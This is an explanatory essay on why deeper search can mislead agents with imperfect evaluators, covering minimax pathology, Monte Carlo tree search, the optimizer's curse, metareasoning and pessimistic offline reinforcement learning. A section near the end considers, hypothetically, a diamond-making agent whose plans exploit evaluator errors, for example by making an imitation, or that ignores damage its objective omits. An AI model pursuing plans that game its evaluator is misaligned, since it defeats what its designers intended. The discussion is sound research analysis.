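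In one example, the program has two moves, B and C, and looks one reply further. The evaluator is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Both replies to B look like losses for the opponent, so the search rates B as good, with a 19 per cent chance that at least one of those two evaluations is wrong. The evaluator also rates B as good when applied to it directly, with an error of only 10 per cent, so the algorithm keeps the direct evaluation. One reply to C looks like a win for the opponent, so the search rates C as bad, with an error of 9 per cent, and the algorithm keeps the search result. The program therefore rates its position as a win. This is wrong only if both moves lose, which has an estimated chance of 0.10 × 0.91, or 9.1 per cent. Using the search result for both moves would have raised that to 17.3 per cent.

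Zuckerman and colleagues tested the algorithm on 5,000 of Pearl's games, each lasting eleven turns, with an evaluator that was wrong 20 per cent of the time. At depth seven, the algorithm made over 20 per cent more correct decisions than minimax. With an evaluator based on the share of winning squares, minimax lost about 10 per cent of its accuracy by depth seven, while the new algorithm did not get worse. In games with similar neighbouring positions, where searching deeper does not make minimax worse, the two performed about equally well.

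The two algorithms also played kalah against each other, with 10,000 random starting boards for each depth. Error-minimizing minimax won more often at every depth tested. However, the games used simplified rules, and the evaluator's error rate of 0.2 was found by trial and error.

These comparisons gave both algorithms the same depth but not the same computing time. Ordinary minimax can use alpha-beta pruning to skip branches that cannot affect its choice, but error-minimizing minimax has to visit them to estimate their errors. In a game without much pathology, ordinary minimax could use the time it saves to search deeper and would probably win. Error-minimizing minimax also assumes that errors are independent, but an evaluator that misjudges one position is likely to misjudge the positions that follow from it. An agent would need a good estimate of its own errors to know where to stop. An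 alternative, combining the scores as if they were probabilities, did slightly better than error-minimizing minimax in some of the tests by Wilson and colleagues.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Many recent game programs, including the Go program AlphaGo, use *Monte Carlo tree search* instead of minimax. The program adds one position to its tree at a time, evaluates it, and includes the result in the average for every earlier position on that path. In the most common version, called UCT, the next move to examine is the one with the highest value of

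average result so far + c × √(log N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the current position, n the number of visits to the position after the move, and c a constant that controls exploration. A larger c makes the program spread its effort more evenly over all moves.

In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked whether extra search could also make Monte Carlo tree search choose worse moves. They built artificial games with an adjustable *critical rate*. In a won position, one move always keeps the win, and the critical rate is the probability that each other move loses it. The rate ranges from 0, where every move keeps the win, to 1, where only one does.

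They proved that at a critical rate of 1, UCT becomes pathological even with a perfect evaluator if c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), where N is now the total number of positions searched. With so much exploration, the program examines all moves about equally and averages the results, and the averages for good and bad moves converge as the search gets deeper. With two moves per position, for example, 100 per cent of the positions two moves ahead are wins after the right first move, compared with 50 per cent after the wrong one. Six moves ahead, the figures are 69 and 66 per cent.

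For a search of 100 positions, the theorem requires c to be about 330, while the standard formula uses about 1.4. In experiments, however, pathology often appeared at much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting, took their evaluator's errors from the chess program Stockfish, and searched between 10 and 100,000 positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually led to worse decisions with every setting they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax also became pathological in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above, even though the evaluator had many distinct values.

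About 40 to 50 per cent of the sampled chess positions had a critical rate above 0.9, which might suggest that looking further ahead would lead to worse moves in chess too. But later in the game, most positions had a rate close to either 0 or 1, whereas the artificial games kept the same rate throughout. UCT showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's game, and the experiments did not test whether it becomes pathological in chess.

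### Why deeper search usually helps in chess and backgammon

There is strong practical evidence that search improves play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a chess program was rated 1,658 Elo without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent. The gains shrank as the search grew, but the last tenfold increase still added 137 points.

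Backgammon programs commonly search a fixed number of turns ahead, so the game provides a direct test of planning depth. In *PureTD*, Strehl (2026) trained a neural network through self-play to evaluate positions and compared it with the established program GNU Backgammon at three search depths. A third program, eXtreme Gammon, rated their errors. A rating of 1.0 means losing an average of 0.002 points per decision by its analysis. Each rating comes from 1,000 games.

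| Planning depth | PureTD error rating | GNU Backgammon error rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

GNU Backgammon has the less accurate evaluator, and it gained more from the extra depth. Its rating improved by 1.70 between depths one and three, compared with 0.51 for PureTD. Its match results also improved with depth. Against PureTD fixed at depth one, GNU Backgammon lost 0.085 points per game at depth one and 0.027 at depth two, and won 0.021 at depth three. But at depth three it took at least 75 times as long as PureTD to choose how to move its pieces. A more accurate evaluator improved play with less computing time than deeper search. PureTD at depth one beat GNU Backgammon at depth two and was about four times as fast.

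An inaccurate evaluator is not enough of a reason to look less far ahead, because how the errors differ between the moves an agent is comparing matters more. If a chess evaluator overrates a certain pawn structure, it will probably do so in most of the positions in the tree, so the error largely cancels out when the program compares them. Zuckerman and colleagues describe an experiment by Sadikov and colleagues on endgames with a king and rook against a king. Deeper searches could produce less accurate values but lead to better moves, because the bias was similar across the positions at the bottom of the tree.

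Independent errors do not cancel in this way, which is why they do so much harm in Nau's trees. Errors that consistently favour certain branches can be even worse, as in the Atari games where evaluators overrated the results of unfamiliar actions. Chess and backgammon programs also use finely graded scores, and backgammon search averages over 21 possible dice rolls, which reduces the effect of independent errors.

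Even in chess, extra search can hurt if the program models its opponent wrongly. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one of the usual pieces. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that the Leela Chess Zero program improves with more search only up to about 800 positions per move when it plays without its queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond that, it begins to play like the strongest programs for ordinary chess, which are weaker at odds chess. A likely explanation is that a deep search assumes nearly perfect replies, against which a player without a queen has little hope, and so undervalues moves that would trouble a human opponent. If so, the remedy would be a better model of the opponent, and limiting search is a reasonable substitute until the program has one.

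## When an agent should correct its estimates instead of searching less

Correcting an unreliable evaluator may be better than limiting the search, as with the opponent model in odds chess. An agent that knows how large the evaluator's errors tend to be can adjust the scores before comparing them, and looking further ahead should then do no harm. Decision theory supports this, but only for an agent that understands its own errors and can compute without using time or other resources.

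### How large the optimizer's curse is

Suppose an agent compares n options. Option i has a true value μᵢ, and the evaluator's estimate is Vᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ averages zero. The agent chooses the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best true value, and the chosen option cannot be worth more than that. On average, the chosen option's estimate is therefore either exactly right or too high.

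If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average overestimate is

σ × ∫ n x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. This comes to 0.85σ for three options, 1.54σ for ten and 2.51σ for a hundred. It never exceeds σ√(2 ln n). With b actions at each step, n is bʰ at depth h, so this ceiling rises only with the square root of the planning depth.

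James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper, and their 2007 correction gives figures for three options that differ in true value. When the options are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations and the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so disappointment shrinks more slowly than it suggested as the options get further apart.

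A decision can be right even when its result is disappointing. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, illustrates this in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) with a tree in which chance first determines the situation and the decision maker then picks one of two options. Picking the option with the higher estimate in each situation can be the right policy. The mistake is to treat the average of those higher estimates as the value of the whole tree.

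A planning agent that compares branches by their highest scores overestimates their value, especially for branches with more outcomes. Suppose one branch ends in two equally good situations and another in ten, and the scores have errors with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score is too high by 0.56σ in the smaller branch and 1.54σ in the larger, so the larger branch looks better by about one standard deviation even if the two are worth the same.

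### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length, is to combine each estimate with what the agent expected before it saw the estimate. Suppose the true values of such options vary normally around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and the evaluator's errors are normal with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of an option's true value is then

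m + k(Vᵢ − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it moves every estimate towards the mean. If the errors vary as much as the true values do, k is one half, and the agent should halve each estimate's difference from the mean.

When m, τ and σ are the same for every option, the correction applies the same increasing linear function to every estimate, so the order of the estimates does not change. The agent expects less from the option it ranks first but still chooses it. Errors of this kind therefore give it no reason to compare fewer options.

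Correcting estimates can change an agent's choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with a number. One box is labeled 50, and that number is exact. The numbers on the other nine range from 36 to 60, and each includes a random error equal to the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The box labeled 60 looks best, but all nine of these boxes hold 45 coins, fewer than the box labeled 50.

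The error on those nine boxes has a standard deviation of about 8 coins. An agent that expected them to hold around 45 coins, give or take 5, would use a k of 0.27 and revise the 60 to 49, so it would take the box marked 50. If it expected the contents to vary by 8 coins instead, it would revise the 60 only to 52 and choose wrongly. The choice switches at an expected variation of about 5.8 coins, so the agent needs a fairly good idea of how much the contents of such boxes vary.

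When an agent doesn't correct its estimates, more search makes choices of this kind worse. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer’s curse* describes a simulated search over a landscape in which some areas have noisier estimates than others. As the search sampled more points, the highest estimate came from a noisy area more often, so the average true value of its choice fell, eventually below that of a random choice.

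Companies that run many online experiments have a similar problem when they use the same data to pick a winning design and to measure its benefit. Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, which makes the result less sensitive to a poor initial assumption about effect sizes.

### Looking further ahead with corrected scores

The correction can make a deeper search safe. In the small tree, action A is certainly worth 6, and action B leads to a choice among four situations. Suppose the true values of these situations vary around 4 with standard deviation τ, and the evaluator's errors have standard deviation σ. An agent with a planning depth of one takes A and gets 6. The table shows the average gain or loss, relative to that 6, from looking two steps ahead.

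| Variation in true values (τ) | Size of errors (σ) | Scores taken at face value | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.74 | 0.00 |
| 1.58 | 1.58 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.40 | +0.43 |

If the agent uses the scores uncorrected, the extra step lowers the average result in two of the three cases, and a depth limit would help. With corrected scores, the extra step never lowers the average result. Correcting the scores is therefore better than limiting depth, which prevents the losses in the first two cases but also gives up the gain in the third. But the scores vary by the same total amount in all three cases, so the agent again needs outside evidence to find the right correction.

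I. J. Good proved a general version of this result in 1967. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set out the proof and its assumptions. Suppose an agent can make a free observation, with possible results p, before it chooses an action a. The expected value of choosing now is

max over a of Σ P(p) E(value of a | p)

and the expected value of observing first is

Σ P(p) × [max over a of E(value of a | p)]

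An agent that observes before choosing can pick the best action for each result, while an agent that chooses now has to use the same action for all of them. Observing never lowers the expected value, because the agent can still pick the same action every time if that is best. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that may set a different tax in each state of a country. Its total income cannot be lower than under the best uniform tax, because it can still set the same tax everywhere.

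An unreliable observation can still help an agent that knows how reliable it is. Suppose a bettor can win or lose a dollar on a horse with an even chance of winning, and a tipster predicts a win half the time. If the horse wins 70 per cent of the time after a favourable tip and 30 per cent after an unfavourable one, the bettor should bet only after favourable tips. Some of those bets will lose, but the average profit is 20 cents per race, including races without a bet. The scores from a deeper search are like tips. If the agent knows how accurate they tend to be, having them cannot make its decisions worse on average, leaving aside the computation they take.

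Hansson and Mayer (1989), in *Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning*, apply this reasoning to search programs. They point out that most of the states a search reaches are no closer to the goal than its starting point. A deeper search then mostly adds states that the evaluator may misjudge. This weakens the common assumption among programmers that looking further ahead makes up for a poor evaluator because states closer to the goal are easier to judge.

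Their program treats the scores as evidence of the true distance to the goal instead of using them directly. It starts with a record of how often each score went with each true distance in solved problems. It also relies on neighbouring states being at similar distances from the goal. For example, if point A is 17 feet from the goal and point B is a foot from A, then B must be between 16 and 18 feet from the goal. If another point a foot from B is 19 feet from the goal, B must be exactly 18 feet away. The program applies the same logic to uncertain distances, so it uses the scores of every state in the tree, whereas ordinary search uses only those of the leaves.

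They tested it on the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, against an ordinary search that moves towards the leaf with the best score. Their program moved towards the goal more than 70 per cent of the time after looking fewer than seven steps ahead and examining about 175 states. The ordinary search had to look 25 steps ahead and examine about six million states to reach 70 per cent. Even then it did little better than chance, because random moves from positions at least 25 steps from the goal are right nearly 69 per cent of the time.

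Much of the ordinary search's apparent improvement with depth also came from 17 positions, nearly all close to the goal, that the evaluator scored exactly. When Hansson and Mayer made those scores inexact, looking further ahead soon stopped helping much. Their own program also had an advantage, because they had built its record from every position in the puzzle. With a record based on 1,000 random positions and the 500 nearest the goal, it needed about 750 states to reach 70 per cent. That is still far fewer than six million, but few real problems are small enough to provide the exact solutions such a record requires.

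### When the agent is wrong about its own errors

If an agent misjudges how large its errors are, correcting its estimates can be worse than limiting its depth. In the first case in the table, the true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2. An agent that believes the reverse corrects its scores too little. It expects to gain 0.43 by looking two steps ahead but loses 0.54, whereas an agent that always stopped at depth one would lose nothing.

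The agent also needs to know whether the evaluator occasionally fails badly. Suppose the true values of plans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's error usually has a standard deviation of 1 as well, but for one plan in a hundred it has a standard deviation of 20. Bayes' rule then gives these estimates:

| Evaluator's score | Best estimate of true value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 |
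| 4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.02 |

A score of 8 almost certainly comes from a failure, so the agent should prefer a plan that scores 4. The correction changes the ranking of the plans here even though every plan has the same chance of a bad error, which cannot happen with normal errors. An agent that didn't know about the rare failures would correct the 8 to 4 and choose the plan that scored 8.

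Testing can easily miss such failures even when a wide search is likely to include one. A check of fifty plans has a 61 per cent chance of finding none, while a search that compares a hundred plans has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves the form of Goodhart's law that comes from random noise. *AISC team report* gives two reasons why an agent will not have the ideal beliefs that a perfect correction needs: good initial assumptions are very hard to specify, and the exact calculation may take too much computation. The first problem gets worse as the agent optimises, because the best-looking actions usually lie where there is little data about true values. The agent then has to rely on its assumptions about the evaluator's reliability where it can check them least. This makes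 the correction much more dependable for ordinary noise than for off-distribution states.

Good's theorem fails for similar reasons. Ahmed and Salow cite work by John Geanakoplos, who showed that free information can harm people who take signals at face value, forget things or engage in wishful thinking. Standard rollback takes its signals at face value, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Ahmed and Salow also describe a case in which information might harm even a careful reasoner. An observer looks at an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions, and can judge the hand's position only to within one step. If the hand points to 53, the observer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the observer pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and loses because the number is 53. If the hand is at an even position, the observer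 bets on odd and loses again, so it would be better not to look. The case is controversial because it requires an observer who cannot tell exactly what they have learned. A program that stores its scores exactly would avoid this problem.

Another exception concerns agents with imprecise beliefs, which cannot settle on a single probability. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to these agents under the plausible existing rules for how they should decide. An agent that could say only that its evaluator is right between 50 and 90 per cent of the time might therefore have no guarantee that more search is harmless.

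### When computation has a cost

Good's theorem covers only free information, but search takes time and energy, so even a well-informed agent has a reason to search less when its evaluator is poor. In the table for the small tree, looking one step further with corrected scores is worth 0.43 when the evaluator's errors are small, 0.06 when they are as large as the differences in true value, and nothing when they are twice as large. If the extra step uses time and energy worth 0.1, only an agent with small errors should take it.

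Metareasoning is reasoning about whether further computation is worthwhile. Russell and Wefald applied it to game programs in the late 1980s, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. Its central quantity is the *value of computation*, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The agent keeps computing while some computation has a positive value, and acts once none does.

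An agent can use the rule to decide where to search as well as when to stop. Searching a branch more deeply is worthwhile only if the result could change the agent's choice, so a clearly inferior branch deserves little attention, however uncertain its value. Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluator, so the difference came from how they chose which positions to examine.

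The exact value of a computation is usually too hard to calculate, so Russell and Wefald treated each search step as though it were the last, while acknowledging that this assumption does not hold in general. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove that this short-sighted rule never continues when the optimal rule would stop, but it can stop too early. Suppose A is worth 6, B is estimated at 4, and one simulation can raise the estimate for B by at most 1.5. One simulation cannot change the choice, so the short-sighted rule stops, even though two favourable results in a row would show that B is better.

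Hay and colleagues also prove that if each computation subtracts c from an optimal agent's score, the agent's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. For example, if knowing every true value would improve the decision by 2 points on average and each computation subtracts 0.1, the average is at most 20. A single decision can take more, and when the results keep conflicting, an optimal agent can lose more points to computation than the decision is worth. A fixed maximum depth would sometimes stop it too early.

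The best time to plan can also depend on where the agent is. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) trained a controller that decides after every step whether a robot should plan further or act. In one simulated task, the robot crosses a radioactive area and receives a dose while it stands still to plan. The controller learned to plan briefly at the start, move to a place with low radiation and do most of its planning there. In one run, it then planned only once more during the rest of the 80-step route.

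The learned controller was trained on 10,000 problems and tested on 1,000 new ones, using a measure of excess cost, which is the cost above that of an ideal route with no planning cost. In the radiation task, a controller that considered only the immediate benefit of planning had 2.4 times the learned controller's excess cost, and one that could plan only at the start had 2.9 times as much. In a racing task with an obstacle that might block the shorter route, the best fixed ratio of planning to acting had 51 per cent more excess cost than the learned controller, which planned more when the obstacle turned out to be present.

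These results favour a flexible limit on planning over a fixed one, but they concern how long to plan when the model is accurate. Budd and colleagues describe metareasoning with an uncertain model as largely an open problem. A controller that misestimates the value of its own computations could easily stop too soon or too late.

### Whether an agent would avoid searches that mislead it

An agent that reasons about its own thinking could also consider which searches are likely to mislead it. Some AI alignment researchers argue that a capable agent would do this even if its designers set no limit on its search. For example, an agent that wants to make diamonds might judge plans with an imperfect evaluator. A few possible plans would get enormous scores for reasons unrelated to diamonds, and a search for the highest score among all plans would find one of them.

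An agent that wants to make diamonds can evaluate a search before running it. If it predicts that the search would return a badly overrated plan that produces few diamonds, it rejects the search. Instead, it considers a few plans of a familiar kind and improves them step by step. It may still pick the wrong plan because of ordinary noise, but it is unlikely to come across the plan with the largest error.

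Critics reply that the agent might find a plan that exploits its evaluator's errors without looking for those errors. Suppose the evaluator cannot distinguish a certain imitation from a diamond, and the imitation is much easier to make. An intelligent agent looking for efficient ways to make diamonds might well discover the imitation, and its evaluator would give that plan an excellent score. The agent may have learned in training to avoid some plans of this sort. But the same training produced the evaluator, so there is little reason to expect what the agent learned to work in new situations where the evaluator fails.

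Defenders of the argument answer that making the imitation requires different steps from making diamonds. An agent that studies geology and copies the way real diamonds form will mostly learn to make real ones. This is plausible if the two processes have little in common, but less so if a small change to a diamond factory would produce the imitation.

If the evaluator badly overrates one plan in a thousand, a warning that independently catches 90 per cent of those plans would leave one plan in ten thousand both badly overrated and undetected.

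| Plans compared | Chance of a badly overrated plan, no warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

The warning lets the agent compare ten times as many plans at the same risk, which is enough for only one more step of planning when there are ten actions at each step. If the critics are right that the warning fails in the same situations as the evaluator, there may be no benefit.

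However, the agent can reject a search without recognising each bad plan. It only has to know that its evaluator badly overrates about one plan in a thousand, which makes a search over thousands of plans risky. A failure rate is easier to learn than a way to detect every failure, and the agent can assume a higher rate in unfamiliar situations. The critics' reply is much weaker against this version of the argument.

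The agent can learn its failure rate only if it later finds out which plans went wrong. For example, a laboratory test might show that its diamonds were imitations. But if its objective omits damage to a flower bed, the agent will never count a route across the flower bed as a mistake. Self-reflection can therefore help with a faulty evaluator, but not with an incomplete objective.

Good's theorem also raises doubts about refusing the search, because an agent that could correct its scores properly could run the search and discount any implausibly high result. Refusing makes sense if the agent expects to take the result at face value, or if examining a plan could damage its judgement, as it might if the agent had to simulate a very persuasive person. Even then, the agent should mainly limit the number and kinds of plans it considers rather than their length, because a long plan made of familiar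 steps may be safer than a short one chosen from thousands.

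## Pessimism: penalising uncertain plans instead of shortening them

Pessimism deducts more from a plan's estimated value where data are scarce, so a planner can favour familiar steps without planning less deeply. It requires only a limit on how wrong each estimate could be, whereas the Bayesian correction requires good assumptions about how the true values of plans vary.

Much of the theory comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot experiment. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) cites medicine and autonomous driving as fields where records are plentiful but experiments can be costly and risky.

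### Why a fixed dataset misleads

An offline agent cannot try an action to find out whether its estimate of that action's value is too high. If an action's outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the average of n recorded outcomes has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The optimizer's curse therefore favours the actions with the fewest records, whose averages are the noisiest.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give an extreme example with 1,000 actions. The first gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 99 per cent, and each of the others gives the same reward with a probability of 1 per cent. The dataset contains 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others. About ten of the others will have given a reward on their only trial, so their average is 1, while the first action averages about 0.99.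 An agent that trusts the averages will almost always pick an action that has only a 1 per cent chance of giving a reward.

The same thing can happen with whole policies, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Buckman and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of a naive learner, which treats its data as an accurate picture of the world. The bound adds the uncertainty about some good policy to the largest uncertainty about any policy. Guaranteeing a good result may therefore require a dataset that is informative about every policy, including the terrible ones. The learner may choose a terrible policy if it overrates it, whereas underrating it does no harm.

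They expect most real problems to be close to this worst case, because good policies are rare and most policies have little data behind them, but they do not prove this. In their experiments, the naive learner did well when the data came from random exploration and poorly when it came from a near-optimal policy that always did much the same thing.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues analyse an algorithm for tasks that last H steps. It starts at the last step and works backwards. At step h, it calculates a score for every action a in every state s:

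Q_h(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated average of V_{h+1} − Γ_h(s, a)

Here V_{h+1} is the value already calculated for the next state, and Γ (gamma) is the uncertainty penalty. If the score is below zero or above the largest reward still obtainable, the algorithm moves it to the nearest possible value. It then chooses the action with the highest score, records that score as V_h(s), and repeats the calculation for step h − 1. Because the penalties pass backwards with the values, even a familiar first action scores badly if it leads only to unfamiliar situations.

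A simple penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. In the 1,000-action example, the first action then scores about 0.98 and none of the others can score above zero, so the agent chooses correctly.

The theorem requires penalties large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty in any state. When that holds, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

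2 × (sum over h of the average of Γ_h(s_h, a_h))

where the averages are over the states and actions that the best policy would encounter. The reason is that a penalised score never exceeds the true value, so the chosen policy is worth at least its score. The best policy's score can be too low by up to 2Γ at each step, once for the error in the estimate and once for the penalty itself. The chosen policy scored at least as high, so its loss cannot be larger than that total.

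Suppose a task has ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the penalty is 0.05 at each step of the best policy's path. The loss is then at most 1, even if the agent knows almost nothing about the rest of the environment. The data therefore need to be good only along that path, and nobody has to know in advance which path that is. If the data do not cover it, the guarantee is weak, but Jin and colleagues prove that in environments with a linear structure, no other method could do much better in the worst case.

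### A penalty that reverses the choice

Suppose an agent looks three steps ahead and compares two routes. It deducts 4/√n for each step, where n is the number of times that step appears in its records.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total reward | 6 | 7 |
| Observations of the three steps | 100, 100, 100 | 4, 100, 100 |
| Total penalty | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Score after the penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 |

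The penalty changes the agent's choice from B to A, while the planning depth stays at three. A depth limit would be a poor substitute here, because B's doubtful step comes first and even a one-step plan would include it.

If the estimates happen to be right, B is worth 7, and the agent gives up 1 by taking A because of the penalty. With nine observations of B's first step and the same estimate, it would have taken B. An offline agent cannot collect the other five observations, so it will keep choosing A.

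The penalty also has to be larger where the evaluator is less reliable. Deducting 3 from both routes would leave B ahead, and Buckman and colleagues make the general point that a uniform deduction achieves nothing. If the penalty is too small where the evaluator is worst, it gives no protection, and if it is too large everywhere, the agent sticks to whatever is most common in the records.

Penalties that come with a proof tend to be too large. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) includes a basic version with a penalty of

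C × H × log(HSA/δ) / √n

for S states, A actions, a failure probability of δ and a constant C. For three steps, ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.1 after 100 observations if C is 1. The total reward in such a task cannot exceed 3 if each reward is at most 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would take about 45,000 observations of each action in each state.

Neural networks make calibration harder because there is no simple count of how often a network has been trained on a situation. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues wrote that the only theoretically justified uncertainty measure for neural networks was a trivial one, which treats every departure from the recorded behaviour as equally uncertain. An agent with that penalty mostly imitates the recorded behaviour and may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data.

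They tested such an agent on four small video games. The agent usually matched the recorded behaviour when that behaviour was good, and improved on it somewhat when the behaviour was more random. But in Freeway it barely improved on imitation, while the naive learner played almost perfectly when trained on some of the same datasets.

### Lower discount factors and shorter simulated paths

Shortening the planning horizon is a crude kind of pessimism. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that planning with a discount factor of (1 − ε)γ instead of γ is equivalent to planning for the worst case over a set of world models. In these models, the original prediction of the next state holds with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise the agent can land in any state, including the worst one. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95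 is therefore equivalent to assuming that the agent has about a 4 per cent chance of landing in the worst state at every step.

This can help a lot when the data are bad. Hu and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot on 50 recordings of moderately good behaviour, then added as many as 100 recordings of random behaviour. They used TD3+BC, an algorithm that also penalises departures from the recorded actions. Scores run from roughly 0 to 100.

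| Random recordings added | Score with γ = 0.99 | Score with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 45.7 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 46.8 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |

The lower discount factor reduced scores by 10 to 15 points with clean data and raised them by more than 40 with noisy data. On a third task, controlling a running robot, it made little difference either way. The best discount factor also rose with the amount of data, as Jiang and colleagues had found with estimated models. Each score is an average of only three training runs, but the differences in the noisy cases are too large for that to matter much.

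Hu and colleagues call the discount factor a coarse form of pessimism because the same number applies to every state, and they say this is why it does not match the best offline algorithms. A planner with a learned world model can be more selective. MOPO and MOReL, both introduced in 2020, train several models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. MOPO deducts a penalty proportional to the uncertainty from each simulated reward. MOReL ends a simulated path with a large negative reward once it enters a region where the models disagree too much. The planner can then follow branches that the data covers well and stop early on doubtful ones, which a single depth limit would not allow. Hallak and colleagues similarly corrected their Atari search by penalising branches that were rare in training.

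Buckman and colleagues point out that disagreement between models has no firm theoretical basis as a measure of uncertainty. Models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and the penalty is then smallest where the agent most needs it. Bayesian methods are an alternative to penalties. They plan over many plausible models instead of assuming the worst. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) develops a Bayesian method that uses long simulated paths.

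### Horizon reduction in offline reinforcement learning

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence that long horizons cause trouble. It reduces the number of estimates that depend on one another. Despite the title, its agents look just as far into the future. The discount factor in the main experiments is 0.999, which corresponds to a horizon of 1,000 steps.

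Many algorithms train an evaluator by moving its estimate for each state towards the next reward plus its estimate for the next state. An error near the goal therefore spreads back to earlier states, and each update can add to it. If every update adds a bias of 0.01 in the same direction, a chain of 4,096 updates accumulates an error of about 41. If each update instead uses 64 recorded rewards before the next estimate, 64 updates cover the same 4,096 steps and accumulate an error of 0.64.

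Park and colleagues tested this on a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. As the lock got longer, performance fell faster with one-step updates than with 64-step updates. The one-step evaluator also had much larger errors in its values, although both evaluators matched their own training targets about equally well. A designer who looks only at the training error could therefore mistake a badly biased evaluator for a reliable one.

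They then used four difficult simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps for each, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the standard methods solved all four tasks, and using a network with 591 million parameters did not fix the problem. Their method, SHARSA, samples 32 subgoals 25 or 50 steps ahead, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and imitates the recorded actions that lead there. The table gives success rates with a billion recorded steps, after the first million of five million training updates.

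| Task | One-step updates | Multi-step updates | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 19% | 20% | 93% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 11% | 7% | 56% |
| Humanoid robot in a maze | 5% | 82% | 48% |

Multi-step updates helped a lot in the maze, but the other tasks needed both multi-step updates and subgoals. No method mastered all four tasks by the end of training.

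These results support using an unreliable evaluator less often, which is different from planning less far ahead. A multi-step update includes more steps of real experience before it uses the evaluator, much as a deeper search includes more steps from an exact simulator. But the recorded actions may be poor, and the update then learns their results instead of those of better actions.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a more basic objection by showing that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. For example, if two first moves have identical results until step thirty, an agent cannot tell from ten-step segments alone which is better. An accurate value estimate at the end of each segment would supply the missing information, but the agent has reason to doubt its value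 estimates.

Other methods from 2026 vary the number of steps. In *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026), the algorithm chooses the length of each segment, and it outperformed fixed-length methods across 50 tasks. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) extends an update through a recorded action only if the evaluator rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. This avoided the failures of both one-step and multi-step updates on the combination lock. But it relies on the evaluator's own ratings to decide when to trust the evaluator, so a large enough error in them could still lead to bad updates.

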